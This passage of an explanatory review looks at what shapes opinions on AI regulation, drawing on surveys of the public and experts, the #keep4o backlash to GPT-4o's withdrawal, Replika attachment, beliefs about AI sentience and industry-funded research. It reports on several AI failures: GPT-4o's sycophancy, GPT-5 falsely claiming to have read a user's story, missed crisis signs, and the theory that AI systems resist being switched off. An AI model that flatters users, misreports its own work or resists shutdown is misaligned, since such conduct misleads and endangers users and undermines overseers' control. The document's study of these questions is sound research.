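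### Fear and trust

Perceived risk was the strongest predictor of support for restrictions in the American survey. Bullock and colleagues measured support for slowing AI development and for banning some advanced systems, such as AI smarter than humans. After adjusting for trust, politics, age and other characteristics, they found that a one-standard-deviation increase in perceived risk was associated with increases of 0.49 standard deviations in support for slowing development and 0.59 in support for bans. These associations are several times as strong as the one between expected job losses and support for oversight in Germany.

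People who think a technology is dangerous have good reason to want limits on it. The link between the two views would be a sign of bias only if something other than evidence had produced the belief about risk, or if people had first wanted a ban and then found dangers to justify it. A survey taken at one time can't rule out either possibility.

Fear also predicts opinions about how strict the rules should be. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli, 2025) analysed telephone interviews with 1,506 people in Germany in June 2023, when the European Union was still negotiating its AI Act. According to its statistical model, 48 percent of people who strongly agreed that they feared AI would become uncontrollable thought the EU's rules were not strict enough. Among people who did not have this fear, the figure was 14 to 17 percent.

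Yet fear barely predicted whether people wanted legal rules for AI at all, because about 90 percent of them did, including people who were not afraid.

Only about 23 percent of these people had heard of the EU's regulation, but more than 90 percent gave an opinion on whether it was strict enough. Many of them can't have known much about it, and people who know so little about a law are likely to base their answers on their general feeling about AI. Fear might have made them think the rules were weak, but believing that governments were failing to control AI might also have made them afraid.

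The German answers also fit the affect heuristic, because people who saw less benefit in AI saw more danger. Among people who strongly disagreed that AI would make everyday life easier, 64 percent strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 23 percent of those who strongly agreed. A general dislike of AI could explain this, but so could experience. Someone who has seen a chatbot fail to follow clear instructions has a sensible reason to think AI is both less useful and harder to control.

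Evidence about trust is less consistent. Bullock and colleagues report that support for restrictions was higher among people who trusted the government more and lower among those who trusted AI systems more. People who trusted AI companies more were less supportive of slowing AI down, but this trust had no clear effect on support for bans once the researchers controlled for perceived risk.

In the raw figures, the main measure of trust in government was unrelated to support for slowing AI down or for bans. Among people with the same levels of trust in companies and in AI, those who trusted the government more were more supportive of these restrictions. In the raw figures, this was roughly offset because people who trusted the government also tended to trust AI companies, and people who trusted the companies tended to oppose restrictions. Holding trust in companies and AI constant is reasonable,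 but the result does not mean that the typical person who trusts the government is especially keen to restrict AI.

Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant relation between support for regulation and trust in either government or technology firms. They asked people in seven countries, two years later, whether AI requires regulation, which is a much milder proposal than a ban. Whether trust is related to support may depend on the kind of rule people have in mind.

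### Professionals, company leaders and officials

Most members of the public have little influence over AI policy, so Lundgren and Tallberg compared 1,632 people who had a high income, a high level of education and a professional or managerial job with 6,446 who had none of these. The better-off group still preferred safety to innovation, but their preference was about 8.5 percentage points weaker.

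Self-interest could explain this, since well-paid professionals are more likely to own shares and to use AI to their advantage. But these professionals also had a stronger preference than others, by a similar margin, for governments rather than technology firms to write the rules. An investor protecting her profits would be unlikely to want that. The survey did not ask about shares, and the researchers had not planned this comparison, so it gives only weak evidence about people with money in AI.

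National interests don't explain the results neatly either. Americans had one of the strongest preferences for safety, although their country has the largest AI companies. In China, the other leading AI power, the preference was too weak to be statistically significant. People in these two countries did not prefer international rules to national ones, whereas people in the other five did. Lundgren and Tallberg compare this with attitudes to trade, which tend to reflect a country's competitive position.

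Just Capital, an American non-profit that polls people on how companies should behave, has surveyed the public, corporate leaders and investors about AI. It found that corporate leaders were more optimistic than the public about how much good AI would do for society. This optimism suits their interests, but they may also have seen the technology work in their own firms. They could be right about its benefits to companies but wrong about its effects on everyone else.

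The most useful evidence on officials comes from American local government. *Local US Officials' Views on the Impacts and Governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of local policymakers in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Most supported government oversight of AI, and many felt they knew too little to make decisions about it. Democrats supported regulation more strongly than Republicans, but Republican support grew to a majority between the two surveys.

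Republican officials' finances probably didn't change much in a year, so self-interest is a poor explanation for this shift. News about ChatGPT is a better explanation, although it could have persuaded officials with new information or simply alarmed them. The party gap is also hard to interpret, because Democrats generally favour more regulation of business. Local officials seldom deal with AI lobbyists or oversee large AI companies, so their views are a poor guide to those of legislators who do.

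### Experts in companies and universities

AI experts know more about the technology than the public and also tend to earn their living from it. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports the Pew Research Center's 2024 surveys of both groups. The experts were 1,013 people in the United States who had written papers for AI conferences or spoken at them.

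| | AI experts | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to benefit them personally | 76% | 24% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 56% | 17% |
| Expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall | 39% | 64% |
| Expect fewer jobs for truck drivers | 62% | 33% |
| Worry more that regulation will be too weak than too strong | 56% | About 60% |

The experts were much more optimistic overall, as one would expect if people tend to favor whatever provides their income. But many of them do benefit from AI, so the 76 percent may largely be right about themselves. The experts were also not optimistic about everything. They were far more likely than the public to expect AI to take truck drivers' jobs, and slightly more likely to be very concerned about people getting inaccurate information from it. They were almost as worried as the public that the government would regulate too little.

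In *Visions, Values, Voices*, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (2025) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers and likewise found them more optimistic than the public. The gap is therefore probably not peculiar to Pew's American sample, but this finding does not establish whether knowledge or self-interest causes it.

Comparing experts with each other is more informative, because they all know a good deal about AI but work for different employers. In the chapter *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*, McClain and colleagues report that 60 percent of experts at universities had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39 percent of experts at private companies. The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

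The gap is consistent with company pay making people think better of AI companies. It could also have arisen without anyone changing their mind, if researchers who already trusted the companies were somewhat more likely to take jobs there.

| | Join a company | Stay at a university |
|---|---|---|
| 500 who trust companies | 300 | 200 |
| 500 who do not | 200 | 300 |

Of the 500 who join companies, 200 (40 percent) distrust the companies, compared with 300 (60 percent) of the 500 who stay at universities. These figures almost match Pew's, but the gap in the example comes from a modest difference in the jobs people chose, not from salaries influencing their beliefs.

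Differences in information could also play a part. A company engineer may have watched colleagues delay a product to fix a fault, while a university researcher mostly learns about companies from their papers and scandals. But the engineer may see only the work her managers want her to see.

University experts have interests too. They compete with companies for talented students and for attention, and some receive grants to study the harm that companies do. If we suspect that company pay makes people too trusting, we should also consider whether an academic career makes them too suspicious. The survey can't show which group is further from the truth, because it has no correct answer to compare them with.

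Company and university experts agree about government but differ in their opinion of companies, which include the employers of one group. This is some evidence that working for a company doesn't make experts hostile to regulation in general, since that hostility might also lower their confidence in regulators. Loyalty to colleagues, inside knowledge or the choice of where to work could explain the difference over companies.

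In some answers, experts differed by gender at least as much as by employer. Among the experts, 63 percent of men and 36 percent of women expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. If companies employ a larger share of men than universities do, this gender difference may explain part of the gap between company and university experts. McClain and colleagues warn that their results describe only the experts who replied.

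Pew questioned each expert only once, so its survey cannot show whether pay changes beliefs. To test that, researchers would have to question the same people before they chose a job and again some years later. If those who joined companies had already been more trusting, the gap would reflect who chose those jobs. If their trust grew only after they joined, the job would be a more likely cause, though they might have become more trusting because they learned something true.

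### Experts who haven't read the arguments

Some experts may dismiss warnings about AI because they don't know the arguments for them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested this explanation by asking 111 AI experts how familiar they were with several ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the theory that AI systems with very different goals will tend to pursue some of the same sub-goals, such as avoiding being switched off. About 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name.

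Experts who knew more about instrumental convergence were less likely to agree that people overstate catastrophic risks from AI. The correlation was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in the answers. The difference was larger for scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among experts who knew this idea well, 15 percent agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41 percent of the others.

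Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with safety research rather than disagreement with it. But the causation may be reversed, since people who already worry about AI are more likely to read about its dangers. The experts who worried most were also slightly less familiar with practical machine learning, so a sceptic could argue that they are the ones with a gap in their knowledge.

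Field also had each participant read one of four short texts, some of which warned about advanced AI. Opinions hardly changed afterwards. This result does not support the idea that sceptics would change their minds if they heard the arguments, though a few minutes' reading is a weak test of what years of study might do.

The survey also allows a comparison between experts in different jobs, who rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Here, AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that is better at scientific research than the best human scientists.

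| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

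Working for a company is probably not the main reason why experts play down the risks, because industry experts and academics gave similar answers. Safety researchers differed from both groups. Industry experts were also the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time.

A safety researcher's career depends on other people taking the risks seriously, so self-interest could explain her answers as easily as an engineer's. The views that led her into the field could also explain her answers, perhaps more easily, since few people would enter it if they thought AI was harmless.

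Field's survey is too small to settle the matter. Only about ten of the participants were safety researchers, and fewer than twenty worked in industry. About 90 percent of the people Field invited did not reply, and those interested in safety may have been more likely to reply. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the survey. Anyone who distrusts surveys funded by AI companies has similar reason to doubt this one.

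### Forecasts and hopes

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, looked for wishful thinking in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI. They tested the writer Kevin Kelly's suggestion that people tend to predict that a technology which could save them from death will arrive just before they would otherwise die. They compared each predicted date with the forecaster's estimated life expectancy and found that the dates did not cluster around the end of the forecasters' lives.

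This is evidence against only one hope. Forecasters could still have chosen dates that helped them raise money or win readers. Many chose dates 15 to 25 years ahead, which is soon enough to seem important but late enough that few people will remember the forecast if it fails. The predictions are also old and came from people who chose to publish them, so they are a poor guide to what AI researchers now expect.

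Field's results provide another rough test of whether people believe what they wish. Most safety researchers in that survey wanted AGI "eventually, but not soon", so wishful thinking should have led them to expect it to be far away. Instead, they were more likely than academics and industry experts to believe that existing methods can produce it, and less likely to think it too distant to worry about.

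So they expected AGI sooner than they wanted it. That expectation could still help their careers, because work on the dangers of AGI seems more important if AGI is near. A founder who tells investors that AGI is close can also benefit from the forecast, but he probably wants it to be true. A forecast of early AGI can therefore serve the interests of both a company and its critics.

The best-known forecasts come from AI Impacts, a research group that surveys researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers, more than a third of whom gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction.

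Critics have objected that AI Impacts receives money from donors who worry about catastrophic AI. The researchers who answered its survey were not employees of the group, and most had no obvious reason to please its donors. The donors' views could still have affected the results through the wording of questions, or because worried researchers were more willing to take part, so it is reasonable to check how AI Impacts chose its questions and participants.

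The wording of a question affects researchers' forecasts. Grace and colleagues asked some participants when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, and the combined forecast gave a 50 percent chance by 2047. They asked others the same question about every occupation, and the date was 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close. Participants were randomly assigned to a question, so their hopes can't explain the 69-year gap.

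Wishes could easily influence forecasts this unstable, but the instability also makes that influence hard to detect. If a change of wording can move the forecast date by decades, a five-year difference between company researchers and academics is only weak evidence that wishes influenced either group.

### Disagreement about facts and values

People who disagree about AI risk may have different values, interests or expectations about what will happen. Koçak, Puranam and Truong studied the reasons people gave in podcast discussions of the subject and found that speakers disagreed mostly about what causes what and what will happen. Differences in values contributed less to the disagreements.

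In Field's survey, experts who believed that future AIs will be tools without goals of their own tended to believe that we can always turn them off and that people overstate the risks. Experts who expected AI to develop a drive for self-preservation tended to think that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophe. Yet 77 percent of all participants agreed that technical researchers should be concerned, which means that many agreed on this despite disagreeing about how AI is likely to behave.

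A consistent set of beliefs about AI may follow sensibly from a single belief about what kind of thing AI is. It may also come from arguing a case, since the experiments on law students suggest that people who do this tend to fit mixed evidence into a consistent story.

A disagreement about facts doesn't rule out self-interest either, because motivated reasoners want reasons that would persuade a neutral observer. An investor who has convinced himself that AI is safe will say that engineers can correct the system's faults, not that he owns shares, and a campaigner whose income depends on alarm will say that they can't. Structured debates between experts can test whether such people change their forecasts when they hear the other side's evidence, which a study of their stated reasons can't do.

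## How users responded when an AI they were attached to was withdrawn

Surveys mostly measure how people feel about AI in general, but people who talk to one chatbot every day may become emotionally attached to it. Companies have sometimes removed or altered such a chatbot at short notice, and many users reacted publicly. Their reactions matter for governance because a company or regulator may need to withdraw a popular system for safety reasons, against the wishes of the people who like it most.

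### The withdrawal of GPT-4o

OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024 and kept it as the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT, for 451 days. In April 2025 the company reversed an update that had made the model too flattering. Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy".

On 7 August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default and removed GPT-4o for most users. Users were protesting within hours, many under the hashtag #keep4o. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that the new model was "wearing the skin of my dead friend". OpenAI restored GPT-4o within days, but only for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026).

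OpenAI also came to describe some users' bond with the model as a safety problem. Wu (2026) records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that later in August the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. In late September the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models partway through an emotional conversation, even if the user had chosen GPT-4o. In November a member of OpenAI's technical staff called GPT-4o "insufficiently aligned", meaning that it did not behave as it should, and publicly hoped it would die soon. By then, several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with ChatGPT had contributed to suicides.

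In January 2026 OpenAI gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had restored the model because some paying users wanted more time to move their creative work and preferred its style of conversation. It also said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so that is still hundreds of thousands of people, and the figure understates demand because people who didn't pay couldn't choose the model.

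### What the protesters wrote

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) covers 1,482 English posts with the hashtag from X between 6 and 14 August 2025. Two researchers read them all. About 27 percent expressed attachment, for example by mourning GPT-4o as a friend. About 13 percent expressed practical dependence, such as a business built around the model, and 6.3 percent expressed both.

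Posts about depending on the model for practical purposes expressed attachment about twice as often as other posts did (93 of 192, or 48 percent, compared with 309 of 1,290, or 24 percent). This may be because people grow fond of a tool they work with every day, or because longer posts mention more things. Either way, we can't neatly divide the protesters into sentimental users and practical ones.

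Many users also objected to having no choice. One wrote that being able to pick whom to talk to was "a basic right that you took away". In 72 posts, users said outright that OpenAI had removed a choice or forced the change on them. Of these posts, 31 percent also used the language of rights or fair procedure, compared with 15 percent of the rest, but they were not significantly more likely to express grief. Lai suggests that the loss of choice turned private complaints into a collective protest. The figures are weak evidence for this, because complaining of a forced change and demanding a right to choose may be the same complaint in different words.

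Two other studies give very different figures for attachment. In *The GPT-4o Shock*, Naito (2025) examined 150 posts from the first 48 hours and found attachment in 78 percent of the Japanese posts and 38 percent of the English ones. Wu used a language model to classify 61,846 posts in 38 languages, written between August 2025 and March 2026.

| Study | Posts analysed | Share expressing attachment |
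|---|---|---|
| Lai | 1,482 in English, over nine days | 27% |
| Naito | 74 in Japanese, over two days | 78% |
| Naito | 76 in English, over two days | 38% |
| Wu | 57,419 in many languages, over eight months | 15% gave trust or a relationship as a reason for keeping GPT-4o |

The studies differ partly because they counted different things. Naito put each post in one category, choosing the one with the stronger emotional tone when in doubt, which probably raised the figures for attachment. Wu counted attachment only when the writer used it as an argument for keeping the model. We can't estimate from these studies what share of GPT-4o's users were attached to it, because people who didn't mind the change had little reason to post. Lai's posts came from only 381 accounts, and Wu's from 6,270.

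Naito attributes the gap between the languages to culture, suggesting that Japanese users are more likely to describe themselves through their relationships. But the Japanese and English posts may have come from different kinds of users, and Naito did not adjust for age or for how people used the model. Naito was the only human coder. The second coder was a version of GPT-5, the model users were complaining about in the posts, and Naito settled the 27 disagreements alone.

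Naito also argues that attachment makes people less willing to accept regulation, but the study did not measure this, because none of its categories covered users' views of any rule. Wu's study comes closer, finding that 21 percent of the posts that made a specific demand opposed changes to how the model behaved, including safety measures such as switching models during emotional conversations. A language model coded the posts, and Wu had checked its coding against a human reader's on 200 posts, but only for the reasons users gave and not yet for their demands.

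### Replika and other companions

In 2023 the company behind Replika, an app that offers a personalised AI companion, removed erotic roleplay from the app. Lai describes a case study which found that users spoke of the change as their companion's death and felt betrayed by the company. The app and its companions still worked, but many users felt that their companion had become someone else.

*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) summarises a comparison of Reddit posts about this change to Replika and about the move to GPT-5. Both changes angered users, but Replika's produced more sadness and more signs of poor mental health. In both groups, users who described the chatbot as a partner were more likely to express distress and to want the old version back.

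The same researchers asked Replika users how they would feel if they lost various things. The users expected to mourn their AI companion more than any other technology, including a favourite app or car, and only a beloved pet ranked higher. They did not expect to be much more disappointed by losing the companion than by losing the other things. People can be disappointed by any product that gets worse, so the difference in mourning suggests that these users were not just dissatisfied customers. These were predictions, though, and people may misjudge how long they would grieve.

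Users do not always protest when they lose an AI companion. When the companion app Soulmate closed, some users tried to recreate their companion on another service, while others grieved as if for a death. Lai points out that #keep4o users seldom wrote about moving to another service. Many saw their companion as inseparable from the model, which OpenAI still had and could restore, so they had good reason to pressure the company.

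### Whether the new model had less empathy

Many protesters claimed that GPT-4o's successors were cold. Keeman and Keeman (2026) tested this claim in *Empathy Is Not What Changed*, using 14 scripted conversations about subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm. They sent each conversation's ten messages to GPT-4o and two newer models, and repeated each conversation five times. A separate language model then scored every reply from 1 to 10 on several qualities.

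| Quality | GPT-4o | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.83 |
| Noticing a crisis | 8.41 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding unsafe advice | 9.70 | 9.28 |

The difference in empathy could have been due to chance, but the other two differences were statistically significant. The largest gaps appeared within single conversations. When a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm described acute distress, GPT-4o's score for noticing a crisis fell to 3.6 in the early replies, while GPT-5-mini's never fell below 7.8. But GPT-5-mini was more likely to give advice that the scoring rules reserved for professionals.

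These results are weaker evidence against the users than they seem. GPT-5-mini is a smaller version of GPT-5, and many protesters were paying customers who had probably used the larger model. The scoring software belongs to the first author's company, and nobody had checked its scores against those of human clinicians. Average scores were also near 9 out of 10, which left little room for a difference to appear.

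The test may also have measured something other than what users missed. It scored whether a reply recognised and accepted a person's feelings, but a user who called GPT-5 cold might have meant that it was less playful or no longer talked in the way she had got used to over a year. The scripted conversations had no such history. Keeman and Keeman suggest that GPT-4o's quality varied more and that users remembered its best moments. Their figures give this little support, since the spread of empathy scores was only slightly wider for GPT-4o than for GPT-5-mini.

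*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants used a model without knowing which one it was. Those who used GPT-5.2, a later successor to GPT-4o, found it slightly more useful and enjoyable than others found GPT-4o, and were 5.6 percentage points more likely to want the same model again. This makes it doubtful that the newer models were worse for people in general. But the participants had not grown attached to GPT-4o, and most users could slightly prefer a newer model while a few suffered a serious loss. A blind test with former #keep4o protesters would be more informative, because knowing a model's name may affect how warm it seems.

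### Biased judgement or a real loss

Attachment may have made users think GPT-4o was safer than it was. Users may also have been accurately reporting the loss of something they valued. Both can be true, and a regulator should correct the misjudgement about safety but count the loss as a harm.

A user who would lose a lot if a model were withdrawn may oppose the withdrawal even if she agrees with the regulator about how dangerous the model is. To show that attachment had biased her judgement of the risk, we would need to know how dangerous she thought the model was, and hardly any studies of #keep4o recorded this.

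The affect heuristic gives some reason to suspect bias, since it predicts that people who feel warmly about a technology will see less risk in it. People may also choose a chatbot for qualities that have little to do with good advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a flattering chatbot, a neutral one and one that challenged them. When asked which they would most like to continue with, 55 percent chose the flattering one, compared with the third expected by chance. They were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

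People don't necessarily want as much flattery as possible. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* slightly preferred the ordinary version of a model to a more sycophantic one, perhaps because the ordinary version already flattered them enough. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that only about 10 percent of users' discussions of ChatGPT's sycophancy were positive, though some people valued it as emotional support.

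Users could also misjudge GPT-4o's safety without any wish to defend it. If a model fails badly in one conversation in 10,000, someone who has had 1,000 conversations with it has about a 90 percent chance of never having seen such a failure. She may be right that it has only ever helped her, but she can infer almost nothing from that about rare dangers to other people. A user in crisis may also not notice that the model has missed the signs of the crisis.

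The evidence of a real loss is stronger. Some complaints were about ordinary tasks, where companionship mattered less. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes a writer who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction and found that GPT-5 falsely claimed to have read a story. Even among the posts in Wu's collection that opposed changes to the model's behaviour, 39 percent argued that nothing else was as good and 30 percent cited the style or quality of its replies, while only 12 percent cited trust or a relationship. But people gave these reasons in public, and someone attached to a chatbot may prefer to complain about quality.

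Some users recognised their attachment and still thought the new model was worse. A woman interviewed for *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) said that her biggest concern was her emotional dependence on ChatGPT, and also that GPT-5 had no warmth or compassion. Acknowledging her dependence makes her more credible about her own feelings, but not a better judge of whether GPT-4o was safe for other people.

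OpenAI had interests too. Restoring GPT-4o only for subscribers gave users a reason to keep paying. Retiring it meant the company no longer had to maintain an old model that had brought lawsuits and bad publicity, so describing users' attachment as unhealthy suited OpenAI. The company may still have been right, but its description deserves the same scrutiny as a user's claim that the model was harmless.

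Attachment made the model harder to withdraw, whether or not it biased anyone. OpenAI reversed its decision within days and took another six months to carry it out. Naito infers that companies and regulators have only a limited time to change a system before too many people are attached to it. The final retirement suggests a milder conclusion than Naito's, because the protest only delayed it. OpenAI went ahead despite the largest wave of #keep4o posts in Wu's eight months of data. A company that depended more on attached users, as Replika's maker does, might have delayed the withdrawal for longer.

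### Whether an AI has a mind

Some attached users believe their chatbot can suffer. If they are right, deleting it might wrong the chatbot as well as the user. A being has moral status if its interests matter for their own sake. Many people think this requires sentience, the capacity for good and bad experiences. A person who loves a chatbot may want it to be sentient, while a person who wants to use, sell or delete it may find it convenient to think it isn't.

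*She's Like a Person but Better* (Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 103 heavy users of Replika and 101 of ChatGPT. The Replika users reported far more love for their chatbot and rated it much more sentient. About 27 percent of them believed some AI was already sentient, compared with 9 percent of ChatGPT users.

Attachment may have led Replika users to see a mind in the app, but people who readily see minds in machines may also be more likely to choose a companion app. For instance, Replika users were more inclined to believe that technology can have a spirit. The two products also behave differently, and an app that acts like a loving partner shows more apparent signs of feeling than one that mostly helps with work.

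Many people were attached to their chatbot without being sure that its human qualities were genuine. In interviews with 15 of the Replika users, about half thought they were, and the rest were unsure. One man described himself as married to his Replika but was not ready to believe that it had thoughts and feelings. Doubt can also be convenient for an attached user. One woman erased a conversation from her Replika's memory after it told her it wanted a break from their relationship, which would be harder to justify if she were sure it had a mind of its own.

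Research on people who eat animals provides better evidence that convenience can affect such judgements. Bastian and colleagues (2012) found in *Don't Mind Meat?* that people attribute less of a mind to animals they consider suitable to eat. In one experiment, participants who expected to eat meat shortly afterwards attributed less of a mind to the animal it came from than those who expected to eat fruit. Expecting to eat meat gives people no new information about the animal's mind, so this difference is hard to explain except as motivated reasoning.

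Caviola, Sebo and Birch (2025) argue in *What will society think about AI consciousness?* that psychological, social and economic factors will shape what people believe about AI, as they have shaped beliefs about animals. People treat dogs as family and pigs as food, although the two have broadly similar mental capacities. They might likewise see a mind in an AI companion but not in a similar model that processes invoices.

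The comparison with animals has limits. Their nervous systems and behaviour resemble ours, which gives scientists some independent evidence of what they feel. A chatbot has learned from human writing, so it can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has any. A meat-eater who denies that a cow can suffer is probably wrong, but we can't say the same of an engineer who denies that a chatbot can. Motivated reasoning also seems most common where evidence is ambiguous, so people on both sides are freer to believe what they want about chatbots.

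Companies could have motives to believe that their models have experiences, or that they don't. If a company accepted that its models had experiences, it might owe them something before retiring them. But a company that sells companionship may gain customers if its product seems to have a mind. Microsoft's head of AI has called research on AI welfare "premature, and frankly dangerous", while its competitor Anthropic has begun doing it. We can't infer from these positions alone that either company is biased.

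If convenience strongly affected AI researchers, we might expect them to be more dismissive than the public of the idea that AI could have experiences. For *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 American adults in May 2024. The median researcher gave a 1 percent chance that AI systems already had experiences, and the median member of the public gave 5 percent. For 2100, the medians were 70 percent for researchers and 60 percent for the public. The researchers were also less inclined than the public to think that AI would never have experiences.

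The groups differed more over policy. About 66 percent of the public wanted immediate government regulation of AI systems with experiences, compared with 41 percent of researchers. Forty-one percent of the public thought developers should never choose to build such systems, compared with 17 percent of researchers. Researchers' interest in continuing their work could therefore have affected which rules they supported without making them deny that AI could have a mind. They may also have had better reasons than the public to think such rules were premature.

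A forecast for 2100 requires nothing of a researcher today, so it is a weak test of whether convenience affects judgement. A better test would adapt the experiment on meat. Researchers could tell a randomly chosen half of the participants that they will soon have to delete an AI system, then ask everyone whether the system has experiences. If that half attributed less of a mind to it, the evidence about the system could not explain the difference, since both groups would have judged the same system.

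## Records of industry money in AI research and lobbying

Technology companies pay for much of the research on their own products, and people on both sides of the argument over AI regulation spend money to influence elections. Unlike wishes and feelings, payments often leave a public record. Researchers can count grants, job titles and campaign spending, but these records do not show whether the money changed anyone's judgement.

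### How money can affect honest research

A company can influence what policymakers know, without asking anyone to lie, by choosing which questions scientists study. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) describes a research council that the American tobacco industry set up in the 1950s. By 1986 the council claimed to have spent over $130 million on independent research, which had led to nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco, and the people in charge of it, usually lawyers, refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The scientists may have reported their results truthfully, but a legislator who read their papers would have learned little about smoking.

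*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) describes several other ways companies can influence research, mostly with examples from social media. Companies can publish the internal studies that make them look good and keep the rest private. They also control data that outsiders need. In the Social Science One project, academics waited almost two years for data from Facebook. After writing several papers, they learned that the data left out nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Bak-Coleman and colleagues saw no indication that Facebook did this on purpose.

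Researchers can also influence a result by choosing how strong the evidence has to be. In one study of Facebook's benefits for well-being, researchers at its owner, Meta, accepted results with a *p*-value below 0.1, which means that chance alone would produce a result at least that strong less than 10 percent of the time. Researchers from Meta and universities used a stricter threshold when they studied possible harms during the 2020 American election. They found that votes for Donald Trump fell 2.6 percent among people who left the platform, with a *p*-value of 0.015. After they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, the *p*-value rose to 0.076 and they treated the result as not significant, though it would have met the threshold used in the well-being study.

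The correction was defensible, because testing many outcomes will produce some apparent effects by chance. But if companies regularly used lenient tests for benefits and strict ones for harms, the published evidence would make their products look better than they are.

Money can change a field without changing any researcher's mind. Suppose ten researchers use methods that tend to find harm from AI, ten use methods that tend not to, and each publishes two papers a year. A company then funds five researchers in the second group, who can now publish four papers each. The field goes from producing 20 papers of each kind to producing 20 that find harm and 30 that don't. Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this "industrial selection". They say it happened in heart medicine, where drug companies funded scientists whose methods tended to show that certain drugs were safe. Many of these scientists became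 prominent, and prominent scientists often edit journals, review other people's papers and advise governments.

A policymaker could apply Bayes' rule correctly to all 50 papers and still underestimate the harm if she didn't account for how the company's money had affected which papers existed. This mistake would not be motivated reasoning, since she could make it even if neither she nor the researchers wanted a particular answer.

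### Sponsored studies in medicine

The effect of sponsorship is easier to measure in medicine than in AI. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that most reports of clinical trials declare who paid for them, and that trials in the same area are often similar enough to compare.

*Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the product worked, and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. The reviewers rated the evidence for the first finding as moderate in quality and the evidence for the second as low. Only four papers covered harmful side effects, too few to show whether sponsorship made a difference.

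The sponsored studies were as good as the others on most of the checks reviewers normally make, and better at keeping people from knowing who had received which treatment. Lundh and colleagues therefore attribute the difference in results to biases that these checks miss. For example, a company could compare its drug with too low a dose of a rival's. A less troubling explanation is that companies mostly pay for trials of products that have already done well in earlier tests.

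The second explanation does not fit all the results. In six of the papers, the conclusions of sponsored studies agreed with their data less often than those of other studies did. A better drug should produce better data, but it would not explain why authors draw conclusions that the data don't support.

*Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* reviews 67 trials of infant formula and reports no significant relation between who paid for a trial and what it concluded. The review probably had too few trials to detect an effect of the size it observed. Positive conclusions appeared in 80 percent of the industry-sponsored trials (32 of 40) and 64 percent of those with other sponsors (7 of 11), a ratio of 1.26, slightly below the ratios in the larger review.

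A newer study also suggests that sponsorship matters. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92 percent of trials funded only by industry favoured the company's product, compared with 80 percent of trials funded jointly by a company and others. The comparison includes no fully independent trials, so it can't show the whole effect of company money.

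Policymakers rely on expert advice as well as studies. *Conflicts of interest and recommendations in clinical guidelines* (Nejstgaard, Bero and colleagues, 2020) compared medical recommendations from people with and without financial ties to companies. In this comparison, a ratio above 1 means that people with ties recommended the product more often.

| Kind of advice | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
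|---|---|---|
| Clinical guidelines | 1.26 | 0.93 to 1.69 |
| Advisory committee reports | 1.20 | 0.99 to 1.45 |
| Opinion pieces | 2.62 | 0.91 to 7.55 |
| Reviews of research | 1.20 | 0.97 to 1.49 |
| All four combined | 1.26 | 1.09 to 1.44 |

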